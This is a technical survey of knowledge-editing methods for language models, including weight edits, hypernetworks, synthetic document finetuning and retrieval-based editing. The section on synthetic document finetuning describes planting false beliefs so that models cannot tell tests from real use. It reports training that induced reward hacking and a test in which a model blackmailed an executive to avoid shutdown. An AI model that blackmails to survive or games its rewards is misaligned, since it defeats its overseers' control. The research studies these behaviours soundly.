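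The cause is that MEMIT computes the key from the subject and the words before it. "John Smith's father is" and "John Smith's employer is" therefore have the same key k but need different values, v₁ and v₂. A matrix W cannot give two outputs for one input, so the least-squares method looks for a compromise. Leaving aside the term that protects old facts, it minimizes

‖Wk − v₁‖² + ‖Wk − v₂‖²,

which is smallest when Wk = (v₁ + v₂)/2. This average may not make the model state either fact.

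Dong and colleagues tested the explanation by putting the relation before the subject, where it can affect the key, as in "The name of the father of John Smith is". This increased the average distance between the keys from 0 to 10.5, compared with about 26 between keys for different people. In tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, editing worked better as the keys moved further apart.

### One value for several facts

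MEMIT-Merge groups the edits by subject and searches for one value v that works for all of them:

v = argmin Σⱼ −log P_v(oⱼ | s, rⱼ)

The sum is over all edits to subject s, and P_v is the model's probability when the edited layer outputs v. One value can support several answers because later layers also process the words for the relation. MEMIT finds a value for each edit separately and then averages them, whereas MEMIT-Merge searches for one shared value that produces every answer.

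With 100 edits to John Smith, MEMIT-Merge succeeded on 51 to 71 percent of them, well below the success rate above 90 percent given in the abstract for larger batch sizes. But 100 edits to one person is an extreme test. In the ChainEdit experiments, which need far fewer edits per subject, MEMIT-Merge got the original edit right in 98.2 percent of cases on Llama and 96.6 percent on Qwen.

The shared value is fragile, however. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) found that models edited with MEMIT-Merge recall the new facts in the wording used for the edit but often fail when questions or instructions ask for the same facts. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they measured how much random noise they could add to the value before accuracy fell below a threshold such as 90 percent. The average limit was 92.9 for a single edit and 23.3 for joint edits to one subject. Rewording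 the prompt shifted the edited layer's contribution by 26.1 on average, slightly more than the limit for joint edits.

They conclude that this excess explains the failures and call it "deterministic", which goes too far. The two averages are close, and a shift caused by rewording may not have the same effect as random noise of the same size. They also find that the term MEMIT uses to protect old facts amplifies small differences between prompts. Replacing that term with a simpler one reduced the average shift to 17.4.

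Merging also requires all the edits to be available at once. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an update rule that processes edits one at a time and, apart from rounding errors, produces the same weights as editing them all at once. This could help methods that generate many extra edits. On LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after 2,000 sequential edits, while batch editing still worked after 10,000. But the rule solves the same least-squares problem as MEMIT, so it would still average two values for one key.

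*Causal Path Alignment* (2025) reports that changing one attribute of a subject can corrupt others that nobody edited, because the edit links the subject directly to the new answer, regardless of what is asked about the subject. *Orthogonal Representation Editing* (2026) finds that edits to different facts also overlap inside the model and interfere with each other more as the number of edits grows.

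### Joint neighborhood optimization

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, plan the required changes together with the protection of other facts. For each edit, their method (JNO) builds a neighborhood containing facts that should change, identified using ChainEdit's rules, and facts about the same subject that should not. For example, if the US president changes, the first lady should change too, but the capital and currency should stay the same.

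They first measured how five existing methods affected such neighborhoods in GPT-J. On average, the methods correctly updated 62.5 percent of the facts that should have changed, but they lost 64.7 percent of the previously correct answers that should have stayed the same. Facts whose keys were moderately close to the edited fact's key updated most often. When the keys were very close, facts that needed different values updated correctly less often. Side effects were more common when the keys were closer and when the protected facts were tightly clustered.

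Huang and colleagues describe these problems as two "pressures" and measure each with the keys of the facts involved. The first is the difficulty of changing several related facts together. For two facts i and j that should change, it is

sᵢⱼ = 1 / (‖kᵢ − kⱼ‖² + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The closer the keys, the larger sᵢⱼ. The other pressure is the risk of a side effect. For a fact i that should change, it is the highest absolute cosine similarity between its key and the key of any protected fact:

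dᵢ = maxₙ |cos(kᵢ, kₙ)|

JNO then chooses the values vᵢ for all the facts that should change by minimizing

L = Σᵢ −log P(oᵢ* | vᵢ) + α Σᵢ (1 + dᵢ) ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σ sᵢⱼ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²,

where the last sum runs over pairs and α and β set the strength of the penalties. The first term rewards the new answers. The second keeps each value near the layer's current output Wkᵢ, and does so up to twice as strongly when a protected fact is close. The third keeps the values of two facts similar if their keys are similar, because a matrix can only send nearby keys to distant values if it amplifies small differences strongly. For identical keys and a small ε, this penalty pushes the two values together, much as MEMIT-Merge does.

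Before changing any weights, JNO checks whether the planned values still produce the new answers. It rejects the edit if the loss exceeds 1.4 on the target fact or on more than one dependent fact. A loss of 1.4 is equivalent to an average probability of about 25 percent per token. If the plan passes, JNO writes it into the weights with an AlphaEdit-style update.

### Results on facts that should change and facts that should stay

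Huang and colleagues applied all 839 Popular edits in their version of RippleEdits in batches of ten. These are the scores for LLaMA3-8B, in percent, with rejected edits included:

| Measure | AlphaEdit | AlphaEdit with ChainEdit | JNO without rejection | JNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 96.2 |
| Logical generalization | 60.5 | 62.7 | 66.4 | 72.1 |
| Combining facts | 43.2 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 58.2 |
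| Subject aliasing | 62.6 | 67.1 | 67.7 | 73.3 |
| Relation specificity | 55.7 | 55.6 | 66.5 | 72.4 |
| Preservation | 41.4 | 47.3 | 57.2 | 63.8 |

The advertised improvement of at least 7.0 percent is relative to the best competing method on each measure. The 7.0 percent figure comes from subject aliasing on this model, where the best competitor scored 68.5. The largest gains were on facts that should stay the same. JNO raised preservation, for instance, by 14.1 points over the best competitor. In one example, an edit moves the basketball player LeBron James from Cleveland to the Los Angeles Lakers. ROME and MEMIT also changed the team that drafted him from Cleveland to the Lakers, while JNO kept Cleveland and correctly updated his team's city and arena.

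JNO rejected only 31 of the 839 edits, yet rejection raised logical generalization by 5.7 points. The gain presumably comes from avoiding damage to other edits in the sequence, since skipping an edit can't make the model reflect that edit's consequences. Huang and colleagues note that each rejection changes the model that later edits start from.

Removing the penalties one at a time shows that they have different effects. Without the second term of the formula, relation specificity fell by 16.3 points and logical generalization by only 1.3. Without the third, logical generalization fell by 10.9 points and relation specificity by 4.1.

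These scores are not comparable with ChainEdit's. Huang and colleagues ran a control experiment with a MEMIT-style update and report 58.5 percent for logical generalization when they edited only the target fact. MEMIT scored 18.6 percent in the ChainEdit experiments. Adding the dependent facts as ordinary edits, which is essentially what ChainEdit does, raised Huang and colleagues' score by 2.7 points, whereas ChainEdit gained 40 points. They tested edits in sequence, but that should make the task harder, so it does not explain their higher baseline.

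The comparison within the same experiment is more useful. The model scored 61.6 for logical generalization and 46.5 for relation specificity when both dependent and protected facts were added as ordinary edits. Planning the values jointly for the same neighborhoods raised these scores to 69.7 and 69.2.

JNO still depends on the quality of its neighborhoods. When Huang and colleagues replaced 30 percent of the neighboring facts with facts from other edits, logical generalization fell from 72.1 to 64.8 and preservation from 63.8 to 53.5. Adding consequences two steps away from the edit raised logical generalization by only 0.6 points in the MEMIT-style version, while the time per edit rose from 6.3 to 10.5 seconds. Huang and colleagues also point out that two edited models can give the same answers about every fact in a neighborhood but different answers about a consequence outside it.

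## Training a model to draw the consequences of a new fact

If training taught a model to work out the consequences of a new fact, an editor would not need to list them. Ordinary fine-tuning rarely does this, because a model can memorize a fact without storing it where its later steps can use it. Researchers have tried training a second network to make better weight changes, training the model on questions it can answer only with the new fact, and training it on thousands of documents that treat the fact as true. With these methods, a model works out more of a new fact's consequences than it does with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, but they work less well for unfamiliar relations or for facts that contradict basic knowledge.

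### PropMEND

MEND's second network, called a hypernetwork, trains on rephrasings of each edit, so nothing in its training rewards it for updating connected facts. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, replaced the rephrasings with multi-hop questions. Each training step works like this:

1. Take the text of a new fact f and compute the gradient of the model's ordinary training error on it, −log p_W(f), where W stands for the model's weights.
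2. Let the hypernetwork transform this gradient, and apply the result to get new weights W̃.
3. Ask the edited model P questions that depend on f, along with an unrelated question x, and adjust the hypernetwork to reduce

L = −(c/P) Σ log p_W̃(aᵢ | qᵢ) + KL(p_W(· | x) ‖ p_W̃(· | x))

The first term is small when the edited model gives the right answers aᵢ to the questions qᵢ. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's predictions on the unrelated question have moved. The constant c, typically 0.1, balances the two. The questions are used only to train the hypernetwork, which then makes new edits from the text of the fact alone.

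Liu and colleagues trained the PropMEND hypernetwork on 3,686 RippleEdits edits and tested it on 500 others, using Llama-3.2-1B. They gave every method the same questions, which avoids the filtering problem in the original tests. They also found that for 1,373 of the 2,959 questions about required changes, the answer appears in the edit itself, so a model can get it right by copying. Fine-tuning all the weights on the new fact gave 76.0 percent accuracy on these questions but 7.8 percent on the rest, slightly below the unedited model's 9.2 percent. PropMEND scored 75.7 percent on the questions that copying can answer and 22.4 percent on the rest. The latter score matched that of putting the fact in the prompt, and no other weight-editing method got above 12.7 percent on those questions.

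Some of that gain may come from the hypernetwork learning what answers RippleEdits questions tend to have, rather than from reasoning. PropMEND raised accuracy from 27.7 to 35.4 percent on facts that should have stayed the same and whose answers were not in the edit, even though an edit gives the model no new information about those facts.

### Relations and entities that PropMEND has not seen

Many RippleEdits questions concern obscure entities that a small model has not learned about. Liu and colleagues therefore built a second dataset, Controlled RippleEdit, from 189 well-known entities and 38 relations. Each new fact is a short story about an invented person or company. Adam Jacobson, for example, was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. One possible question is what currency is used in the country where he was born.

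They trained the hypernetwork on 4,000 such stories and tested it on questions with familiar or unfamiliar entities and relations. A larger version had 3.4 billion parameters instead of 163 million and trained on 30,000 stories. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B, in percent:

| Test questions | No edit | MEMIT | PropMEND | Larger PropMEND | Story in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar entities and relations | 8.0 | 16.0 | 64.0 | 98.5 | 63.1 |
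| New entities | 6.8 | 16.1 | 34.7 | 42.2 | 59.4 |
| New relations | 10.5 | 13.9 | 33.3 | 42.9 | 58.6 |
| New entities and relations | 9.1 | 9.6 | 17.7 | 17.8 | 51.9 |

Scaling up let the model answer nearly all the familiar questions correctly but didn't improve its results when both the entities and the relations were new. The hypernetwork seems to learn how to connect new facts to particular relations and entities, and much less about drawing consequences in general. Missing knowledge can't explain the low scores in the last row, because the same model answered about half of those questions correctly with the story in its prompt.

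The method depends on its multi-hop training questions. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with rephrasings in a version that edits only five layers, accuracy on familiar questions fell from 56.7 to 10.6 percent. Once trained, PropMEND adds 102 seconds to a run of 50 edits, compared with 1,059 for MEMIT.

The tests covered only single edits and short answers, and in preliminary trials PropMEND tended to make longer answers worse. The stories in Controlled RippleEdit are also easier to learn than a typical edit in one respect. Adam Jacobson is unknown outside them, so the model has no earlier information about him to overwrite.

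### Background stories and questions that need the new fact

Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, train the model itself for each set of edits. Their method has four steps:

1. **Write a story.** Gemini 3 writes a short news report that explains each new fact. If Google's headquarters are now in New York, the story describes a corporate restructuring that leaves the old campus in Mountain View as a technology hub.
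2. **Write questions.** The unedited model recalls related facts and combines them with the new one. If Robert Sterling becomes the head of McDonald's, it might ask for the slogan of the company he leads. The prompts request 30 to 60 questions per fact, and a filter removes those that don't need it.
3. **Get answers from a teacher.** A copy of the unedited model answers the questions with the story in its prompt. It gives either the final answer alone or its written reasoning as well.
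4. **Train the student.** The edited model learns to match the teacher's predictions, and in nine out of ten cases it has to do so without the story.

The training minimizes

KL(p_θ(r | c, q) ‖ p_θ′(r | q)),

where r is the teacher's response, c is the story and q is the question. The original weights are θ, and θ′ adds LoRA weights. Self-Edit also trains a model on its own questions and answers, but it asks about the event itself. Here the new fact is usually a step on the way to a different answer.

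Gao and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on MQuAKE's false facts and on FictBio, a set of more plausible updates in which invented people take over real offices and companies. The table shows the percentage of multi-hop questions the model answered correctly when it wrote out its reasoning first. For the direct-question rows, they used the same teacher and student but trained the student only on questions about the edited fact itself.

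| Training | FictBio | FictBio, several new facts combined | MQuAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 3.6 | 20.8 | 14.2 |
| Direct questions, final answers only | 92.0 | 84.4 | 41.8 |
| Direct questions, with reasoning | 44.4 | 45.8 | 60.8 |
| Multi-hop questions, final answers only | 94.4 | 99.0 | 43.6 |
| Multi-hop questions, with reasoning | 89.8 | 58.3 | 83.0 |

For plausible updates, multi-hop questions helped only a little. Direct questions alone already gave 92.0 percent on FictBio, and ordinary fine-tuning on direct questions and answers gave 83.5 percent. The clearest benefit was on test questions that combine two or three new facts, but all the scores on these questions are multiples of 1/96, which suggests that each of three runs used only 32 questions.

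For MQuAKE's implausible facts, the student model needed training on the teacher's reasoning as well as its final answers. A student trained on final answers alone got 89.0 percent of the questions right when it answered immediately, but only 43.6 percent when it reasoned first, because its reasoning could bring up the conflict between the new fact and its earlier training. In one case, the model recalled the new fact that Harry Kendall Thaw had married Vishal Bhardwaj, called it fictional and went back to its old answer. On FictBio, by contrast, training on the teacher's reasoning hurt performance, and Gao and colleagues found that the student sometimes repeated irrelevant steps from that reasoning.

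The method still involves listing consequences, although the model now generates the list. For the false fact that Martin Luther King Jr. was a citizen of Vietnam, the training questions asked about the capital, currency and official language of his country, much as MQuAKE's own questions would. A good MQuAKE score may therefore reflect some memorized answers. Performance stayed stable with half as many training questions, so it can't depend on covering every case. The edits also reduced accuracy on neighboring facts, from 96.5 to 87.1 percent on MQuAKE with the best-performing training.

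### Bare facts as temporary premises

Gao and colleagues also replaced the stories with one-sentence facts. The models then recalled the new facts less often and did worse on multi-hop questions, especially if they had trained on the teacher's reasoning. Given only a bare fact, the teacher wrote remarks such as "even if it's conflicting with real-world knowledge, I have to go with it". Training on such reasoning may have taught the student models to treat the fact as a premise for one question, so they returned to what they knew before when the fact was no longer in the prompt.

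The teacher's prompt also differed between stories and bare facts. With bare facts, it stated that the fact was the most recent real-world knowledge and replaced anything the model knew. With stories, it included the question but no such statement. The statement may itself make a model less likely to treat the fact as true, so some of the difference could come from the wording. Still, *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* also found that removing the story from similar training made edited models worse at chaining facts.

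### Synthetic document finetuning

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) goes further and trains the model on thousands of texts built around the fact. It comes from AI safety research, where the goal is often to make a model act on something false. A tester may want a model to treat a test as real use, since a model that detects a test may behave better than usual. Researchers also plant false facts as bait to see whether a model will misbehave, and replace dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. They also build "model organisms", which are models with a known flaw or belief, to test whether detection methods work. The safety group Apollo Research uses SDF regularly, according to *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*.

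Training on documents can change what a model does as well as what it states. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained a model on texts that discussed, but did not demonstrate, Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how its work is scored. The model then exploited such flaws more or less often depending on the documents, though the researchers call these results preliminary. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) reduced a model's harmful behavior when acting autonomously by training it on documents about its intended values.

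Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, generate the documents in stages. They start with a "universe context", a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true. A language model proposes types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and ideas for each type. It then writes the documents and revises them once. The plan in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) illustrates the scale, with 11 key facts, 75 document types for each fact, 40 ideas for each type (33,000 ideas in total) and up to 10 documents for each idea.

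The universe context serves as a deduction anchor. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, the length of a year might change, or something else might keep it the same. The context can specify the answers to such questions before anyone writes a document, so that all the documents are consistent.

Slocum and colleagues usually trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, which cost roughly $80 per fact to generate. Training on these alone made the model bring up the fact in unrelated conversations. To prevent this, they mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document. They trained the model on the text after the tag but not on the tag itself, so it learned to write about the fact mainly when the tag was present. This greatly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

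### Testing how deeply a model holds a fact

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, and compared SDF with AlphaEdit and with prompts written to be as convincing as possible. One of the facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, not 350°F. They tested three things:

- **Use in related questions.** The model might write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.
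- **Resistance to pressure.** They told the model that its training had included something false and asked what it really believed. They also had it look for errors in a text that assumed the fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns of conversation.
- **Internal representation.** They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states, to distinguish true statements from false ones, and applied them to statements of the implanted fact.

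AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It was at a disadvantage, because the researchers had to break each universe context into single sentences with a replaceable object, and many of the facts don't fit that form. Making more edits per fact didn't help. Prompted models applied the facts to related questions about as well as SDF models did, but they often abandoned the facts under pressure. SDF models kept most of the facts and sometimes tried to persuade the opponent.

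How well a fact took hold depended on how plausible it was:

| Kind of fact | Example | Result with SDF |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Held under pressure |
| False version of an earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Held under pressure |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held under pressure |
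| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often used in answers but easily shaken |

The model trained on the gravity example used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Across the 24 facts, the probability the untrained model assigned to the false answer explained around 60 percent of the variation in scores on most tests. Training on more documents helped with obvious falsehoods, while 2,000 to 10,000 documents were enough for the model to adopt the more plausible facts.

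Longer reasoning didn't undo the training. In a test of six facts on Qwen3-32B, Slocum and colleagues prompted the model to think critically and look for contradictions, and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. The model changed its position partway through in at most 10 percent of cases. When reasoning about cakes, it mentioned that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F. Models that reason for much longer, or that have been trained to question their own beliefs, might do better.

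### Why consistency mattered more than realism

To find out which properties of the documents matter, Slocum and colleagues began with a poor set. Some documents contradicted the universe context, some mentioned the fact only vaguely, and some contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They had Claude revise the set in different ways, each aimed at one kind of flaw. Making the documents agree with the context or state the fact more directly strengthened the implanted beliefs considerably, while making them look more authentic helped much less.

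This makes sense because the model learns to predict the text, so documents that agree all push its predictions the same way, while contradictory ones partly cancel out. The training error doesn't depend on whether a document looks real. In other experiments, it made no difference whether claims were attributed to well-known institutions, invented ones or none. Before training, Llama rated many of the documents as obviously machine-written, but it still learned from them. Even a notice at the top of every document, stating that the text was synthetic and meant to instill a false belief, weakened the model's belief only in the obvious falsehoods.

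Learning failed completely when Slocum and colleagues replaced the documents with example conversations whose instructions labeled the facts false and told the model to pretend they were true. After training, the model stated the false facts only when given those instructions. They suggest that the training changed how the model role-plays but not how it ordinarily answers. The students that learned from bare facts in the story experiments may have failed for a similar reason, since their teacher was also answering as if a claim it did not accept were true.

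The variety of the training documents mattered most for whether models drew the consequences of a fact. Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents each time but varied the number of different prompts they used. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the universe context. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about as well as the other models but applied the fact much less in related tasks. Apparently, repetition is enough to teach a model a fact, but the model needs to see the fact in many settings before it can use it elsewhere.

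However, a model that updates related beliefs more fully can also change beliefs that should stay the same. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts*, a 3-billion-parameter model changed related beliefs in the expected direction but also changed control beliefs. An 8-billion-parameter model preserved the control beliefs more reliably but did not always update the related ones strongly.

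### Facts supplied through a trained prompt tag

SDF needs a new training run for every set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that accepts any fact placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand false facts, putting the relevant fact in the tag before each document. They also included ordinary questions with an empty or irrelevant tag, and some true facts so that the tag would not always signal a falsehood. They tested the model on false facts it had not been trained on.

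A model that writes "the provided facts say" is following an instruction, so the main measure counts only responses that act on the fact without mentioning its source. By this measure, the model nearly matched ordinary SDF on questions about a fact's implications and on rough estimates, but was weaker on practical tasks such as debugging code, where it cited the prompt far more often. In separate runs, training on more facts improved results on new ones. On simple questions, the share of responses that acted on a new fact rose from 9 percent for the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after 10,000.

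Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without naming the tag. The result was still weaker than ordinary SDF when users pushed back. Across 80 facts, the model held its position after two challenges in 47 percent of conversations before reinforcement learning and 55 percent after, compared with 0.6 percent for the original model.

Results were less encouraging on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, it acted on about 90 percent of new ones but did so without citing the prompt at most 20 percent of the time. Most of its apparent belief therefore came from following the tag. Sutradhar and Roger expect beliefs to become harder to install as models get better at detecting conflicts with their existing knowledge.

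The tag has one advantage over ordinary SDF, which is that it does less damage to a model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. The original model gave an average probability of 0.008 to the answer "real" when asked about made-up entities such as the "Ondari River". The average was 0.343 after ordinary SDF on a single fact and 0.116 after training with the tag.

### What these tests cannot show about belief

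Unlike portability, the tests for related questions measure whether a response fits a world where the fact is true or one where it is false. A judge model classifies each response, and Slocum and colleagues exclude the ambiguous ones. The results can show that a fact influences answers several steps away, but not what share of the required changes the model made, because no answer key lists those changes.

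Reading the model's internal states doesn't settle whether it believes an implanted fact either. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most implanted facts as true, but they did the same for facts given only in a prompt, which models soon gave up under pressure. As a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a falsehood this way doesn't show that the model disbelieves it, because the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up traces of that style.

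Sutradhar and Roger also used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal states into the words they point toward, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken" among the top ten. Just after reading a false fact in the tag, the original model averaged 0.53 such words, while the model trained with the tag averaged 0.01, the same as for true facts. However, a low count did not predict which facts the trained model would defend under push-back. The correlation between the two was 0.03 before the reinforcement learning and −0.37 after it. The reinforcement learning also makes the behavioral results harder to trust, because it rewarded the model for never mentioning the tag, and a model can learn to do that without believing anything new.

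The evidence is weakest for beliefs about the model's own situation, which safety testers would most like to control. Sutradhar and Roger put Qwen3.6-27B, after the same training, in a scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid a shutdown. It blackmailed the executive in 13 of 120 runs without an added fact and in 8 of 120 when the tag stated that the company's mailbox was real. The difference is too small to show that the fact had any effect, and they do not claim that the model believed it.

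## Keeping the edit in text and reasoning from it

An editor can also leave the weights alone, store each new fact as text, and let the model work out the consequences when someone asks a question. Nobody has to list those consequences in advance or train the model on them. On RippleEdits, this approach has handled connected facts better than weight edits since the first tests in 2023. But the old fact stays in the weights, so the model can still use it at any step of its reasoning.

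### One question, step by step

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EchoEdit*, give the example "What is the capital of the country where Benny Bailey's music genre originated?" The memory holds two false facts: Bailey, a jazz musician, plays doo-wop, and the capital of the United States is Harrisville. A typical system would go through these steps:

1. Split the question into three. What genre does Bailey play? Which country does that genre come from? What is that country's capital?
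2. Retrieve the stored fact closest to the first sub-question. It gives doo-wop, which overrides the model's own answer, jazz.
3. Put "doo-wop" into the second sub-question. No stored fact applies, so the model answers from memory that doo-wop comes from the United States.
4. Put "the United States" into the third sub-question. The stored fact gives Harrisville, which overrides Washington, D.C.

If the system fails to retrieve the fact about Harrisville, the model answers "Washington, D.C." from memory. A failure to retrieve Bailey's new genre is harder to notice, because jazz also comes from the United States and the model would still arrive at Harrisville. For this reason, *PokeMQA* (2023) introduced hop-wise accuracy, which counts a question as solved only if every intermediate answer is right. *Consistency-Aware Parameter-Preserving Knowledge Editing Framework for Multi-Hop Question Answering*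 (Deng, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists results in which MeLLo with GPT-3.5 gave the right final answer to 57.4 percent of MQuAKE questions but got the whole chain right for only 28.8 percent.

Retrieval gets harder as the memory grows. In a test by Ren and colleagues with 1,000 stored facts, the model answered 76 percent of questions about the edited facts correctly when the retriever supplied only its best match, and 91 percent when the retriever supplied five candidates and the model chose among them.

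A model may not use the right fact even when it is in the prompt. *TASK Memory* (2026) tests models on rephrased questions that they had answered with the old fact before receiving the new one. With the new fact in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B still gave the old answer 46.3 percent of the time and Qwen3-8B 9.3 percent. The models also applied the new fact too widely. On questions about neighboring facts that they had previously answered correctly, they wrongly gave the new fact's object in 20 and 24 percent of cases. Adjusting the models' internal states as well nearly eliminated the first error and greatly reduced the second, but that method no longer relies on text alone. Other models do better with single facts. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of the five models followed a supplied passage at least 94 percent of the time.

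*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) finds that models use an update more readily if its text names the question it affects. A note that Messi has joined Inter Milan doesn't mention leagues, so a model might overlook it when someone asks which league he plays in. Splitting the question helps because the first sub-question is about his club.

A reasoning chain can also fail at a step that no edit changes. *Reason-KE++* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which an edit makes NASA the manufacturer of the Volkswagen Caddy, and the question asks where the manufacturer has its headquarters. A model trained with an earlier version of their method correctly identified NASA as the manufacturer but placed its headquarters in Houston instead of Washington, D.C.

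### RippleCOT, CAPE-KG and EchoEdit

The three systems below differ in how much they prepare before a question arrives. Each row shows the percentage of MQuAKE questions the system answered correctly, along with the score of the best competing method in the same test. Scores are not comparable across rows because the models and benchmark versions differ.

| Method | What it stores | How it separates old and new facts | Score and best competitor |
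|---|---|---|---|
| RippleCOT | A list of new facts and a set of worked examples | Checks whether a retrieved fact contradicts the answer | 87.3 against 33.8 (Vicuna-7B) |
| CAPE-KG | A graph of original facts and a separate layer of edits for each case | Sends each sub-question to the original facts or to the edits | 78.4 against 48.3 (LLaMA2-7B, all cases edited) |
| EchoEdit | A graph of the facts around each edit, with consequences already worked out | Removes outdated facts and compares two answers at each step | 68.6 against 58.2 (Llama-3.1-8B) |

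*RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) requires the least preparation. It puts five worked examples in the prompt, each with a new fact, a question, the reasoning and the answer. For an edit that makes the actress Ellie Kemper a citizen of Croatia, the reasoning goes from her to Croatia and from Croatia to its head of state. The examples made a large difference for Vicuna-7B, which scored only 20.0 percent when told just to think step by step. But in the main tests the examples came from MQuAKE itself, so they also showed the model the kinds of questions in the test.

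RippleCOT's advertised gains of 7.8 to 87.1 percent are hard to interpret. The largest is the difference from fine-tuning, which scored 0.2 percent. On RippleEdits with GPT-J, RippleCOT scored 47.5 percent, slightly below ROME and MEMIT. Newer reasoning models write out reasoning steps without being shown examples, so RippleCOT is now mainly of historical interest.

CAPE-KG, by Deng and colleagues, addresses two weaknesses of KEDKG, an earlier system that keeps all edits in one graph. When KEDKG can't find an entity, it queries the model, which may return the old fact. KEDKG also keeps only one edit when edits from different MQuAKE cases conflict.

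CAPE-KG gives each case its own layer of edits on top of the shared graph. If a sub-question's subject or relation appears in one of the case's edits, the system searches that layer. Otherwise, it searches the original facts. If the search fails and the sub-question seems to concern an edit, CAPE-KG puts the edit into the prompt before asking the model. Removing this retrieval procedure lowered accuracy from 79.8 to 53.3 percent, far more than removing either of the other two components.

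Across three models, CAPE-KG beat KEDKG by an average of 20.67 percentage points on MQuAKE's false facts. The gain was 11 to 13 points when one case was edited at a time and about 30 when all 3,000 were edited together. KEDKG gets much worse as edits accumulate, while CAPE-KG hardly changes because it consults only the edits for the current case. Being given the few edits that could matter makes sense if each user has a private set of facts. For a public update that should apply to everyone, the system would have to find the relevant edit among all the others, and these results don't show how well it would do that.

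EchoEdit does the most preparation. It collects the Wikidata facts around an edit, adds related ones that the model recalls, and has a language model write a rule for updating them. In one example, the knowledge graph wrongly gives Kenya as Barack Obama's birthplace. When an edit corrects this to Hawaii, the rule also changes his citizenship from Kenyan to American. This rule has the same problem as ChainEdit's, since people are not always citizens of the country they were born in.

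To answer a question, EchoEdit uses a small planning model, trained on a larger model's output, to write one sub-question at a time. It answers each sub-question twice, once from the graph and once by giving the model the edit as text. If the answers differ, another component picks the one that fits the edit better. If neither is valid, the planner discards the sub-question and writes a new one. Removing the graph reduced accuracy on MQuAKE's false facts the most, from 68.6 to 32.8 percent. Removing the planner reduced it to 56.5 percent. On MQuAKE's real-world changes with Qwen2.5-7B, EditCoT scored 75.3 percent and EchoEdit 74.8, although Shi and colleagues describe EchoEdit's advantage as consistent across all tasks.

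All these results depend on MQuAKE, which is easier than it looks for methods that put facts in the prompt. Wu and colleagues found that in 1,852 of the 3,000 standard cases, the final answer is also the new object in one of the supplied facts, so a model may answer correctly by copying it. When they added two irrelevant facts for each relevant one in these cases, EditCoT's accuracy fell from 64 to 27 percent.

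Training on final answers alone doesn't fix the reasoning either. When Wu and colleagues rewarded a model only for its final answers, it got 94.7 percent of them right but only 16.3 percent of the intermediate ones. Rewarding the steps as well raised intermediate accuracy to 87.2 percent and left final accuracy almost unchanged. Some of the missing intermediate answers may have been steps the model didn't write in the required format.

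### Selective Contextual Reasoning against weight edits

He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, proposed a much simpler system, Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR). A retriever finds the stored facts most similar to the question. The model then picks the one the question is about, or replies that none fits. If it picks one, SCR adds that fact to the prompt as an update. Otherwise, the model answers as usual. The selection step is necessary because a similar fact can be irrelevant. For example, a question about Messi's birthplace closely resembles a stored fact about his club.

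Ren and colleagues compared SCR with weight editing on ZsRE, a collection of questions and answers commonly used to test edits. These are the scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to reason on the output of DeepSeek-R1, after a sequence of edits:

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.36 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.62 |
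| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.26 |

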